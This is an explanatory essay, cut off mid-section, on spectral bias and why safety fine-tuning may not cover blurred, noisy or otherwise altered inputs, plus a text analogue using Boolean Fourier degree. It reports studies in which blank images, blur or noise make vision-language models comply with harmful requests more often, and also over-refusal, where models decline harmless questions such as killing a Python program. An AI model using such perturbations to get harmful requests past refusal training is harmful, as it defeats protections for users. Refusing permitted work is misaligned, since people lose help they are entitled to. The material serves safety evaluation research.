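# Spectral bias and gaps in what safety fine-tuning covers

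## What frequency means for an input and for a model

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give an already trained AI model so that it handles harmful and borderline requests properly. In models that accept pictures or sound as well as text, this training may not carry over to altered versions of an input. Suppose a model's safety examples contained only clean pictures. It may decline a harmful request that arrives with a clean photograph but comply with the same request when the photograph is blurry, grainy or recompressed, whereas a careful person would decline every time.

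Refusals can shift with details that are irrelevant to the request. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the text of each request the same and attached a blank white image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding questions without the image and 63% with it. Pixtral 12B, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 48% of harmful requests without the image and 81% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses hardly changed. These results concern only the presence of an image, so they suggest that blur and noise could also affect responses but don't measure either effect.

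Frequency gives a single scale for comparing blur, noise, fog and compression, based on which components of an image each one changes. If refusal training covers only part of that scale, a tester can look for the uncovered parts by testing inputs at different points along it.

### Refusal training

Refusal training is the part of safety fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the simplest version, developers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to produce that refusal. Many also add reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people prefer. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, calls refusal training the most common approach to safety in language models and notes that the result can be shallow and brittle.

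With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from plain refusal to what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe-completion training, which penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness within those limits. A model trained this way may answer the safe part of a risky question. Counting only its refusals will underrate its safety, so it makes more sense to judge whether its answers do harm.

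### How an image or a sound reaches the language model

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can also take images as input. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, used in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The encoder is a network that turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers called features. A second, smaller network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of features into a single visual token, a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then reads visual and text tokens in one sequence. In the earlier Qwen 2.5 version, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors sit in the context like those of any other token. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them directly into the first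 three layers of the language model.

Most audio-language models follow the same pattern, which the *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) summarizes as encoder, adapter and language model. In the system that the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes, software first resamples the sound to 16,000 measurements a second. It then cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows and measures the sound's strength in each of 128 frequency channels. An encoder condenses the resulting chart, called a mel-spectrogram, into tokens that each cover about 160 milliseconds. One exception is the speech model in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026), which has no separate encoder. Instead, a linear layer passes the spectrogram to the language model.

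With this structure, refusal can fail in two places. The encoder may lose the detail that made an image harmful, so the language model receives nothing harmful to refuse. Or the encoder may pass the detail on in an unfamiliar form, which a language model that learned to refuse from clean images may not recognize. More refusal training of the language model could fix the second problem, but it could not restore detail that the encoder has lost.

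A model can refuse to answer a question about a picture even while the picture is influencing its output. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) instructed three vision-language models to abstain whenever an answer was uncertain or not plainly visible. The models then declined questions about ordinary pictures that they had answered without the instruction. To test whether the models had stopped using the picture, the researchers replaced it with a corrupted copy and measured the change in the model's internal score for the first word of its reply. The score changed, so the picture was still influencing the output when the model declined. The experiment used harmless questions, and it shows only the case in which a model has the information but withholds the answer.

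### Input frequency

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. A musical chord is the familiar case. The air pressure at a microphone traces one complicated curve, and the transform recovers the separate notes and the loudness of each. In an image the waves are stripe patterns, in which brightness rises and falls smoothly from one side to the other. For a single row of N pixels the sum looks like this:

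I(x) = A₀ + A₁ cos(2πx/N + φ₁) + A₂ cos(2π·2x/N + φ₂) + …

Here I(x) is the brightness at pixel x. A₁ is the strength of the wave that completes one cycle across the row, A₂ is the strength of the wave that completes two, and so on. Each φ shifts its wave left or right. A whole picture needs waves at every angle, so each wave completes u cycles across and v cycles down, and its frequency is √(u² + v²). Adding all the waves together gives the original picture exactly.

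Input frequency is how quickly one of these components varies across space or, for sound, across time. As *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) illustrates, a picture that shows large structures such as tree trunks but little leaf detail consists mostly of low frequencies. Leaves and sharp edges add higher frequencies.

The zero-frequency term, A₀, is the image's average brightness. A picture of one uniform shade has no other frequency components. This term may matter for refusal, although people who analyse images by frequency often discard it because it would overwhelm the other terms. Zhang and colleagues also compared a black canvas with a white one of the same size, which differ only at zero frequency. On the same 100 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rates with the two canvases differed by 22 percentage points.

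The energy of a wave is the square of its strength. A band is a range of input frequencies that a tester treats as one unit, and its energy is the sum of the energies of the waves inside it. A filter keeps some bands and removes others. The low-pass filter in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) transforms the image, sets every component outside a central block of low frequencies to zero, and transforms the result back. The output looks like a blurred photograph. The paper's high-pass filter keeps a block of high frequencies and removes the rest, leaving faint outlines and texture.

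Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies. *NFIG* (2025) states the usual rule of thumb that a component's energy falls roughly as one over the square of its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the energy. The measured exponent varies between images, and *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a typical value nearer 2.4 than 2. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for encoders, exponents from 2 to 2.4 put roughly half to four-fifths of the energy, excluding average brightness, in the lowest tenth of the frequency range, which contains fewer than 1% of the waves.

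The lopsided spectrum explains why noise counts as a high-frequency alteration. Yin and colleagues point out that random pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. The noise is therefore strongest relative to the picture at high frequencies, where the picture has little energy of its own. Many kinds of blur also act at high frequencies, by removing or changing fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast act mainly at low frequencies. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail more coarsely than broad shapes, so heavy recompression also does most of its harm at high frequencies.

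Energy is a poor measure of importance, though. The small print on a bottle's label accounts for very little of a photograph's energy, but it may be the only detail that makes a request dangerous.

A frequency band that is present in an image may not reach the language model. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) divided images into twelve bands and tested how well a simple linear formula could predict each band's share of the energy from the activations inside two widely used vision encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. The predictions were better for every band when they used the middle layers rather than the final output. Some frequency information therefore becomes harder to extract just before the point where many systems pass the encoder's output to the language model. It is uncertain how much this matters for refusal, because predicting a band's energy shows little about whether the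 encoder still recognises a weapon or a word.

A sound recording with 16,000 measurements a second cannot hold any frequency above 8,000 hertz, half the sampling rate. Testing higher frequencies is therefore pointless for a system that resamples its input to that rate, as Qwen3.5-Omni does.

### Function frequency

"Frequency" has a second meaning in the study of neural networks, and confusing the two leads to wrong predictions. Function frequency is how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls it response frequency and distinguishes it at the outset from the frequency of an image.

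A stripe detector shows the difference. Take a pattern s of very fine stripes, and let the detector's score for an image x be

f(x) = c · ⟨x, s⟩

where the brackets mean "multiply the image and the pattern pixel by pixel, then add everything up", and c is a constant. The result measures how much of the stripe pattern the image contains. Double the strength of the stripes and the score doubles; triple it and the score triples. The detector responds to a high input frequency, but its output climbs in a straight line, with no wobble anywhere, so its function frequency is low.

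The reverse is just as easy to construct. A model could switch between refusing and answering a dozen times as a solid-colored image is brightened from black to white. The input changes only at zero frequency, the lowest possible, but the output has a high function frequency.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, varied the two quantities independently. They used the formula

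S(X) = α(1 + sin(2πf⟨X, Fₖ⟩))

in which X is the image, Fₖ is a stripe pattern of input frequency k, α sets the size of the effect, and f sets how fast the value oscillates as the amount of that pattern grows. They used S to distort the training labels of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and checked how readily the networks picked up the distortion. With f fixed, the networks learned it more easily when the stripes were broad (low k, though not zero) than when they were fine.

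The frequency of an input and the frequency of a model are defined separately, but they interact once a network trains on natural images. The researchers did not determine why. Natural images may supply denser examples along the low-frequency directions, or their high-frequency components may be too weak to learn from. The convolutional design of the networks could also be responsible.

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit low function frequencies before high ones, so it concerns the second meaning of frequency. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin et al., 2019) describes the functions that networks learn first as varying globally without local fluctuations. The stripe detector is about as simple as a function can be by this standard, so spectral bias does not imply that networks learn blurry shapes first and fine detail later.

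For refusal, the relevant output is the model's tendency to decline. Blurring a picture step by step gradually removes its high input frequencies. If the tendency to decline changes slowly as the blur increases, a model that refuses the clean picture should also refuse a mildly blurred one, but if it changes abruptly, a slight blur could end the refusal. This is an inference from the definitions, and only measurement can show which case applies to a given model. Text has no input frequencies of this kind, so applying the idea to written prompts requires a substitute, such as the number of features a model must consider jointly.

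Some safety papers use "spectral" in a different sense, to describe methods based on the singular values of a model's weight matrices. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is one example.

### The coverage gap and over-refusal

To say how much worse safety fine-tuning works on altered inputs, a tester needs a number. The usual raw material is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs that draw a harmful response. The coverage gap compares how far fine-tuning lowers that rate on two versions of the same test:

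gain = attack success rate before fine-tuning − attack success rate after fine-tuning

coverage gap = gain on ordinary inputs − gain on altered inputs with the same meaning

Suppose fine-tuning cuts attack success from 60% to 5% with clean images, and from 60% to 25% with blurred ones. The gains are 55 and 35 points, so the coverage gap is 20 points.

The subtraction matters because an alteration can change a model's behaviour before any safety training, but the resulting gap can mislead. Suppose training cuts attack success on clean images from 60% to 5%, a gain of 55 points. If the blur is so heavy that the original model could not make out the picture, attack success on blurred images might start at 20% and also fall to 5%. The gain is then only 15 points and the gap is 40, although the finished model is equally safe with both kinds of image. The opposite case is worse. If attack success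 on altered inputs falls from 90% to 35%, the gain is again 55 points and the gap is zero, but the model still gives a harmful answer more than a third of the time. The gap is therefore not much use without the four rates used to calculate it.

Whether a blurred input counts as one "with the same meaning" also depends on where the harmful request is. If the request is in the text and the picture is incidental, no amount of blur changes it. But when the request depends on something in the picture, that detail has to stay legible, because otherwise the test measures how well the model can make out blurred pictures.

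Attack success rates from different studies may not be comparable either. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when a classifier judges the response harmful. Chhabra and colleagues describe their main measure as the share of harmful prompts whose response shows no sign of refusal. A rambling, useless reply could count as a success by the refusal test but not the harm test, and noisy or blurred images may well produce more such replies.

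Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a harmless request. The coverage gap does not measure it, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero under every alteration. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the blank canvas cut attack success from 18% to zero but raised refusals of harmless questions by 51 points.

Noise can have a similar effect. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of over-refusal in vision-language models, a noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 0.70 to 0.82. Refusal rates for the Gemini and GPT-5 families changed by less than 0.05 on average across the alterations tried. Testers who blur or add noise to images paired with harmful requests should therefore do the same to images paired with a matched set of harmless requests.

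## Predicting which frequencies training leaves unlearned

In simple cases, the theory of spectral bias predicts how much longer a model will take to learn a rapidly varying rule than a slowly varying one. This can help a safety team predict, before running any tests, some of what a model will fail to learn if its fine-tuning is short or its data are narrow. The theory does not predict whether refusals will hold up better under blur or under noise, which depends more on how much the training images vary in each frequency band and on what the model learned before safety fine-tuning.

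### The order in which networks fit waves

To see the bias directly, Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on a curve whose frequencies they knew. They added ten sine waves, which completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1, and sampled the sum at 200 evenly spaced points. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. During 80,000 training steps, the researchers repeatedly took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared the strength of each wave with its strength in the target.

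The network learned the slow waves first. It did so even when the researchers made the fastest wave ten times as strong as the slowest, although correcting the fast waves would then have reduced the error more.

The high-frequency parts of the trained network's output were also more fragile. When the researchers nudged all the weights in random directions, these parts deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency parts. A rapid oscillation seems to depend on many weights being precisely matched. If the same holds for refusal, later training or compression could damage the rapidly varying parts of a model's refusal behaviour first, but the experiment involved only sine waves.

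A Fourier transform over every possible image is impractical, so for handwritten digits the team used an indirect test. They added a wave-shaped error to the training labels and tested the network on new digits with correct labels. Low-frequency errors did lasting damage because the network learned them along with the digits. High-frequency errors hardly affected the best score it reached, because the network learned the digits before it learned the errors. Stopping training at that point would have produced a good classifier.

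How easily a network learns fast waves also depends on how the data are arranged. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers call such a region a data manifold. As a simple stand-in, Rahaman and colleagues placed their training points on a flower-shaped curve in a plane and defined the waves along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves. A function that changes slowly across the plane can change quickly along a winding curve, just as a path that zigzags across a smooth hillside goes up and down many times. A rule that looks intricate within a dataset may therefore be simple for the network to learn.

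In the same experiments, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights both reached nearly perfect accuracy on a flower with 20 petals, yet they gave quite different answers elsewhere in the plane. Blurred and noisy pictures may lie off the manifold of clean ones. If so, two models with equally good refusal rates on clean images could behave differently on altered ones, and their training scores would not reveal the difference.

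### Why some patterns take longer

The usual explanation for this order relies on the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how far a training step on one input changes the output for another. Suppose a network gives the output f(x) for input x, and training minimises half the squared error, summed over the examples. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δθ = −η Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

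Here rᵢ is the current error on example i, and ∇f(xᵢ) lists how sensitive the output for that example is to each weight. If the step is small, the output for any input x changes by

Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

The kernel K is large for two inputs when their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so a correction to one output carries over to the other.

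Applied to the training examples, the formula turns the list of errors r into (I − ηK)r, where K is now the matrix of kernel values for every pair of examples and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error that a training step shrinks without changing their shape. Each step multiplies the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ by (1 − ηλ), so the fraction left after t steps is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. The error falls below 5% of its starting value in 29 steps if ηλ is 0.1, but takes about 3,000 steps if ηλ is 0.001.

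The argument assumes that K stays the same during training, which is strictly true only for infinitely wide networks. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a version for two-layer networks of finite width. With enough units and examples, the error along each set of leading patterns shrinks to a small remainder, and the smallest eigenvalue in the set determines how fast. Patterns with large eigenvalues also need fewer examples and a narrower network. For data that cover a sphere evenly, the patterns are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, and the guarantee is stronger for the smoother ones.

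They checked the order with a network of 4,096 hidden units and 1,000 training examples in ten dimensions. The target combined harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4, where a higher degree means more variation across the sphere. The error in degree 1 vanished first and the error in degree 4 last, even when the higher degrees were stronger. The network still learned the lower degrees first when three-quarters of the data lay on one half of the sphere, even though the exact theory no longer applied.

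Cao and colleagues also point out that a network can learn at most n independent components of a rule from n examples. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so even a rule that is just a weighted sum of them has far more weights than a few thousand safety examples can determine. The model's architecture and earlier training must determine the rest.

### How learning time depends on frequency and density

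Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, showed that for points spaced evenly around a circle, the eigenvalue of a wave with k cycles falls as 1/k². Learning time therefore grows as k², so a wave with ten times as many cycles takes a hundred times as long to learn. They trained shallow and deep networks on single waves until the error had fallen to 5% of its original value, and measured exponents for the growth in learning time from 1.94 to 2.15. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models commonly use, the exponent was 2.34. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, learning time grew roughly as k³.

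These rules predict the order in which a network learns frequencies better than they predict how long each one takes. In one demonstration, a network was trained to fit the sum of a wave with 4 cycles and a wave with 14. It fitted the 4-cycle wave after 50 epochs, or passes through the data, but needed about 22,000 to fit the whole curve. The square rule would suggest that the whole curve takes about 12 times as long, but it took more than 400 times as long.

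Real data are also uneven. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), Basri, Galun and colleagues found that the time to learn frequency k on a circle grows as k²/p, where p is the local density of training points. They divided the circle into regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. The sparsest region took 3.89 times as long to learn as the densest, close to the predicted factor of 4. On a sphere, a fourfold difference in density produced only about a threefold difference in learning time, a weaker effect than predicted, which they attributed to sampling. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extends the proof of frequency bias to a wider class of uneven datasets.

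Suppose that 5% of a safety dataset's images are blurred and the rest are clean, that the two kinds occupy regions of equal size, and that the model has to learn refusal separately in each. Under the density rule, the blurred images would take 19 times as long to learn. That is probably a large overestimate, because clean and blurred pictures of the same thing have much in common and a model rarely has to learn them separately. Training for longer also has a drawback. In their 2020 experiments, Basri and colleagues found that by the time a network had fitted a slow signal in a sparse region, it had also fitted most of the rapid noise in a dense one. The equivalent in safety training would be a model that memorised the quirks and labelling mistakes of its clean examples before it learned to refuse with blurred ones.

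### Why input frequency needs a different argument

These results all concern function frequency. In the circle experiments, k counts how often the correct answer rises and falls as the input moves around the circle. Training can also leave gaps by input frequency, through a simpler mechanism that a linear model is enough to show.

Let a model compute a refusal score from the strengths of the waves in an image:

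f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here xₖ is the strength of the wave with input frequency k, and wₖ is the weight the model gives it. Suppose the correct score gives every frequency a weight of 1 and the model starts with every weight at 0. Suppose also that the strengths vary independently from image to image around an average of zero, with variance vₖ. If training minimises half the average squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in wₖ by (1 − ηvₖ). This is the kernel rule with the variance vₖ in place of the eigenvalue.

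The power of natural images falls roughly as 1/f², so we set vₖ = 1/k². With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights progress as follows.

| Input frequency | Variance in the data | Progress towards the correct weight after 50 steps | Steps needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 71.8% | 119 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 26.9% | 478 |
| 8 | 0.0156 | 7.5% | 1,916 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 1.9% | 7,668 |

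The weight at frequency 16 lags only because the training images vary so little at that frequency. Spectral bias does not contribute, because the score, like the stripe detector's described earlier, has a low function frequency in every direction.

A team that watched only the training loss would wrongly think training was nearly complete. The squared error over these five frequencies falls by about 95% in the first 50 steps, because almost all of it came from the lowest frequencies. Ordinary spectral bias can also make the loss misleading. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that high-frequency error often remains after the loss has levelled off.

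A weight that training has barely moved can still be harmless. If w₁₆ is still close to zero, blurring away frequency 16 or adding noise there has almost no effect on the score. The weight becomes a safety gap when pretraining has left it large and unsuitable. Suppose w₁₆ started at 3 rather than 0. After 50 steps it would still be 2.96, and noise with a variance of 1 at that frequency would add about 8.8 to the variance of the refusal score. That would swamp the correct score, which varies by only 1.3 across ordinary images.

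At the extreme, the safety images may have zero variance at some frequency. Heavily downsized pictures, for example, contain nothing at the highest frequencies. The weight for that frequency then receives no gradient and keeps its pretrained value, however long the training continues. Whether the model is safe on inputs that contain that frequency depends entirely on its earlier training.

Adding noise to the safety images would supply the missing variation, but it would also change what the model learns. If the noise has variance s and the correct answer stays the same, the weight moves towards v/(v + s) instead of 1. At frequency 16, noise with a variance of 0.1 speeds up learning about 27 times and lowers the final weight to 0.04. In effect, the model quickly learns to ignore that frequency, which is useful if fine detail is irrelevant to the request but harmful if the request depends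 on it. Image classifiers trained on distorted pictures show similar trade-offs.

Unlike this model, a real network does not keep a separate weight for each frequency. A training step on a clean image changes weights that also process blurred ones, so refusal may spread to bands that the safety data never covered, or it may get worse there. The optimiser matters too. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the linear model, this would make all the weights learn at roughly the same speed, except those with no gradient. Yet Rahaman and colleagues used Adam and still found that the network learned low frequencies first, presumably because no single weight in a deep network controls a single frequency.

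### Function frequency in working image classifiers

Most of the evidence so far comes from circles, spheres and sine waves. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for spectral bias in full-sized image classifiers. They distorted labels along particular stripe patterns, and also in a way that rose and fell with the overall magnitude of an image. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 learned the slowest-varying distortions almost immediately but did not learn the fastest-varying ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks of the same design learned a given frequency more readily.

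The label method requires a new training run for every measurement, so the team also devised one that works on finished models. They gradually blended one test image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the classifier's output at each step. A Fourier transform of those outputs shows how much of their variation along the path is rapid. They compared paths between images of the same class with paths between images of different classes.

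The more accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers were smoother within a class and changed more sharply between classes. This difference widened with longer training, more data and better augmentation. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the difference also grew during training, although some models became less smooth within classes as well as between them. ResNet50, a standard classifier, was least smooth within the most varied classes.

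A good model should respond the same way to a clean picture and a blurred copy, but it may need to change its answer abruptly between a harmful request and a harmless one that closely resembles it. Refusal training therefore shouldn't aim for a low function frequency everywhere. Harmful requests also vary greatly, like the images in ImageNet's more diverse categories, so some unevenness among them would be unsurprising. The blending method could be adapted to check this by measuring how a model's tendency to refuse changes between a clean image and a degraded copy.

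One possible cause that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues left open is that fine stripes are weak in natural images. The linear model suggests how this could make label distortions along those stripes harder to learn. If the amount of a fine pattern barely differs between photographs, a distortion that depends on it barely changes the labels, so training has little error to correct. The same mechanism holds back w₁₆. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), which studies image generators, cites evidence that deep convolutional networks also tend to fit the low spatial frequencies of their data first. The two biases therefore often act in the same direction in practice, but changing the data can separate them.

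### Exceptions to the usual order

Spectral bias depends on how a network is built. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) removed it by replacing the ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from zero to a peak and falls back to zero. In a simplified one-dimensional network with n units, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows as n⁴ for ReLUs but stays bounded for Hats, so a Hat network should learn all its patterns at similar speeds. They also trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on a sum of three sine waves. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the lowest-frequency wave first, while the Hat network showed no such bias.

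Other designs prevent a network from learning certain frequencies at all. Basri and colleagues proved in 2019 that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, the constants usually added to each unit's inputs, cannot represent waves with an odd number of cycles greater than one. When such a network was trained on points from a three-cycle wave, it fit every point by combining waves with even numbers of cycles, but it was badly wrong between the points.

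Developers can also weaken the bias deliberately. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave a network ready-made waves at many scales and a mechanism for emphasising the useful ones. The network learned high frequencies faster than comparison networks with the same waves. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists other methods, including losses that change how much rapid variation counts and starting weights chosen with frequency in mind. These techniques mostly come from work on equations, signals and forecasting, so their effect on refusal is an open question.

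According to the survey of earlier work in *Natural Spectral Fusion* (2025), the usual progression from low to high frequencies can break down under strong augmentation or when training conditions change during training. This is the exception most relevant to safety data, since safety fine-tuning may involve both. A team that adds many blurred and noisy images partway through training can't assume that the order seen in the sine-wave experiments will hold.

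### What changes in fine-tuning

The classic experiments started from random weights and often ran for thousands of epochs. Safety fine-tuning starts from a capable model and is usually brief. It also often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them.

In one respect, the kernel account should suit fine-tuning better than training from scratch. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights, which is a good approximation only while the weights stay close to their starting values. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) argues that this approximation often fails for networks of realistic width but largely holds in fine-tuning, where the weights move little. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) also notes experimental support for it in pretrained language models. *A Theoretical Framework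 for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) works on extending the mathematics to pretrained starting weights.

The approximation does not hold automatically, though. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, and compared it with its straight-line approximation. They varied a penalty that held the weights near their pretrained values. On a sentiment task, the two models' predictions diverged by 0.32 with the strongest penalty and 0.54 with none. Accuracy was 89.3% with the strongest penalty, 91.6% with none, and highest, at 93.0%, with a moderate one. The penalty therefore improved the approximation and harmed the model only when it was excessive. The paper also cites earlier work by Malladi and colleagues, in which kernel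 behaviour appeared in some fine-tuning runs but not in others.

The smallest eigenvalue of RoBERTa's kernel was almost always close to zero. In those cases, under the (1 − ηλ) rule, any realistic amount of fine-tuning would leave at least one pattern of corrections across the examples unlearned. The experiment does not link that pattern to a high frequency of any kind.

The main obstacle to applying the theory to fine-tuning is that pretraining changes which patterns a network learns quickly. Sine waves are the natural patterns for an untrained network with evenly spread inputs. After pretraining, the kernel depends on the features the model has acquired, and the model learns patterns that fit those features fastest. The boundary between photographs of cats and dogs may be very intricate in terms of pixels, but a model that already represents the two animals differently can learn to separate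 them in a few steps. The distinction between harmful and harmless pictures could be equally easy to learn, or it could be slow because representing it didn't help the model during pretraining.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derived exactly which rule fine-tuning learns in a simple network where each input dimension has its own pathway. When several rules fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty on a dimension depends on how heavily pretraining used it. With balanced layers, a starting scale of 0.1 and output weights reset to zero, their formula gives a small weight on a dimension that had a pretrained weight of 1 a penalty about five and a half times smaller than the same weight would have on an unused dimension. If the dimensions were frequency bands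 of an image, fine-tuning would favour the bands that mattered in pretraining, whether low or high.

But the effect depends on the network's starting weights. With other starting weights in the same model, fine-tuning does not reuse the features that pretraining used, and it may or may not develop new ones. Small starting weights in the earlier layers let a network both reuse and refine old features. In experiments, the same settings affected performance in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on arithmetic. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model rarely knows which of these conditions applies.

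With LoRA, a rank-r correction to a layer can respond to at most r independent directions in that layer's input. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used rank 8 in layers with 768 inputs, so each correction ignored all but eight combinations of them. If clean images determine which eight, the correction would not respond to harmful content that an alteration moves out of those directions. This restriction need not cause a gap, because a model has many layers and the learned directions can be ones that blurred and clean images share. Malladi and colleagues proved a limit on how far LoRA's kernel can differ from that of full fine-tuning.

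*SpectralLoRA* (2026) uses "frequency" in yet another sense, to mean how quickly values vary across the rows and columns of a weight matrix. It investigates whether LoRA's corrections consist mainly of slow variations, much as a JPEG file stores mainly the slow variations across a picture. A correction that varies slowly across the matrix could still make a model highly sensitive to fine detail in an image, so the result does not help predict which altered images will get past refusal training.

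The kernel itself gives a more direct prediction. Suppose a model trains on a single clean image x, and x′ is a blurred or noisy copy. By the formula for Δf, each step changes the copy's refusal score by K(x′, x)/K(x, x) times the change for the original. Say the refusal score must rise by 2 points for the model to switch from complying to refusing, and training raises the clean image's score by 4. If the ratio is 0.9 for the blurred copy, its score rises by 3.6 and the model refuses. If the ratio is 0.3 for the noisy copy, its score rises by only 1.2 and the model still complies. With many training images, the predicted change is the sum of their contributions.

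This calculation has the advantage of using the pretrained model as it is, without assuming that high frequencies are harder to learn. It can also be fairly quick for small models. Using 32 examples, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel in 33 to 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took up to 46,096 seconds. They did not compare clean and altered images, so using the ratio to predict refusal is an inference from the theory. The prediction would be least reliable after long fine-tuning, which gives the kernel time to change, or after reinforcement learning, which does not follow the squared-error rule used in the derivation.

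## Applying the idea to text prompts

Text has no pixels or sound waves to blur, but function frequency still applies to it, because a model's tendency to refuse can change slowly or abruptly as the wording changes. Researchers make this precise by describing an input with yes/no features and counting how many of them a rule must consider jointly. This count, called the degree, takes the place of frequency. It helps explain why models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The best-known gaps in text refusals are more simply explained by omissions in the safety data.

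### Degree in place of frequency

Suppose a request has two features. Let a be +1 if it contains a violent verb and −1 if it doesn't, and let b be +1 if the target is human and −1 if not. A rule that refuses only when both are present is

f = (1 + a + b + ab)/4

where 1 means refuse and 0 means answer. The last term, ab, depends on both features at once. If a model learned everything except this joint term, its score would be (1 + a + b)/4.

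| Request | a | b | Full rule | Without the joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a neighbour | +1 | +1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Kill a process | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Thank a neighbour | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Start a process | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1/4 |

The incomplete model's score leans towards refusing "kill a process", which only means stopping a computer program, and its score for the real threat is less decisive. The features and scores are illustrative, not measured from a model.

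Any function of yes/no features has exactly one expansion of this kind:

f(x) = Σ λ_S χ_S(x)

S runs over every subset of the features, χ_S is the product of the features in S, and λ_S is the strength of that term. Mathematicians call this a Fourier expansion because it writes the function as a sum of these products, much as a sound can be written as a sum of waves. The degree of a term is the number of features in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among its terms with nonzero strength.

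Losing the joint term doesn't always change the decision. If the model refuses whenever its score exceeds 1/2, both columns of the table lead to the same four decisions. But if developers make the model more cautious by lowering the cut-off to 1/5, the full rule still works, while the incomplete one also refuses "kill a process" and "thank a neighbour".

For other rules, no cut-off helps. Arming a bomb and disabling a smoke alarm are dangerous, while disabling a bomb and arming a smoke alarm are safe. If c is +1 for "arm" and −1 for "disable", and d is +1 for the bomb and −1 for the alarm, the correct rule is (1 + cd)/2. Without the joint term cd, every request scores 1/2, so the model cannot separate dangerous requests from safe ones.

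Models do refuse harmless questions that sound harmful. XSTest is a set of such questions, together with unsafe counterparts. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, gave Llama 3 70B standard safety training and found that it refused 18.8% of the harmless questions. Their example of such a question is "How to kill a Python program?" A missing joint term would produce these refusals, but so would safety data that contained no harmless uses of "kill".

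### Sensitivity and noise stability

An expansion over n features has 2ⁿ possible terms, so listing them all soon becomes impractical as n grows. Sensitivity and noise stability summarise the expansion without listing every term.

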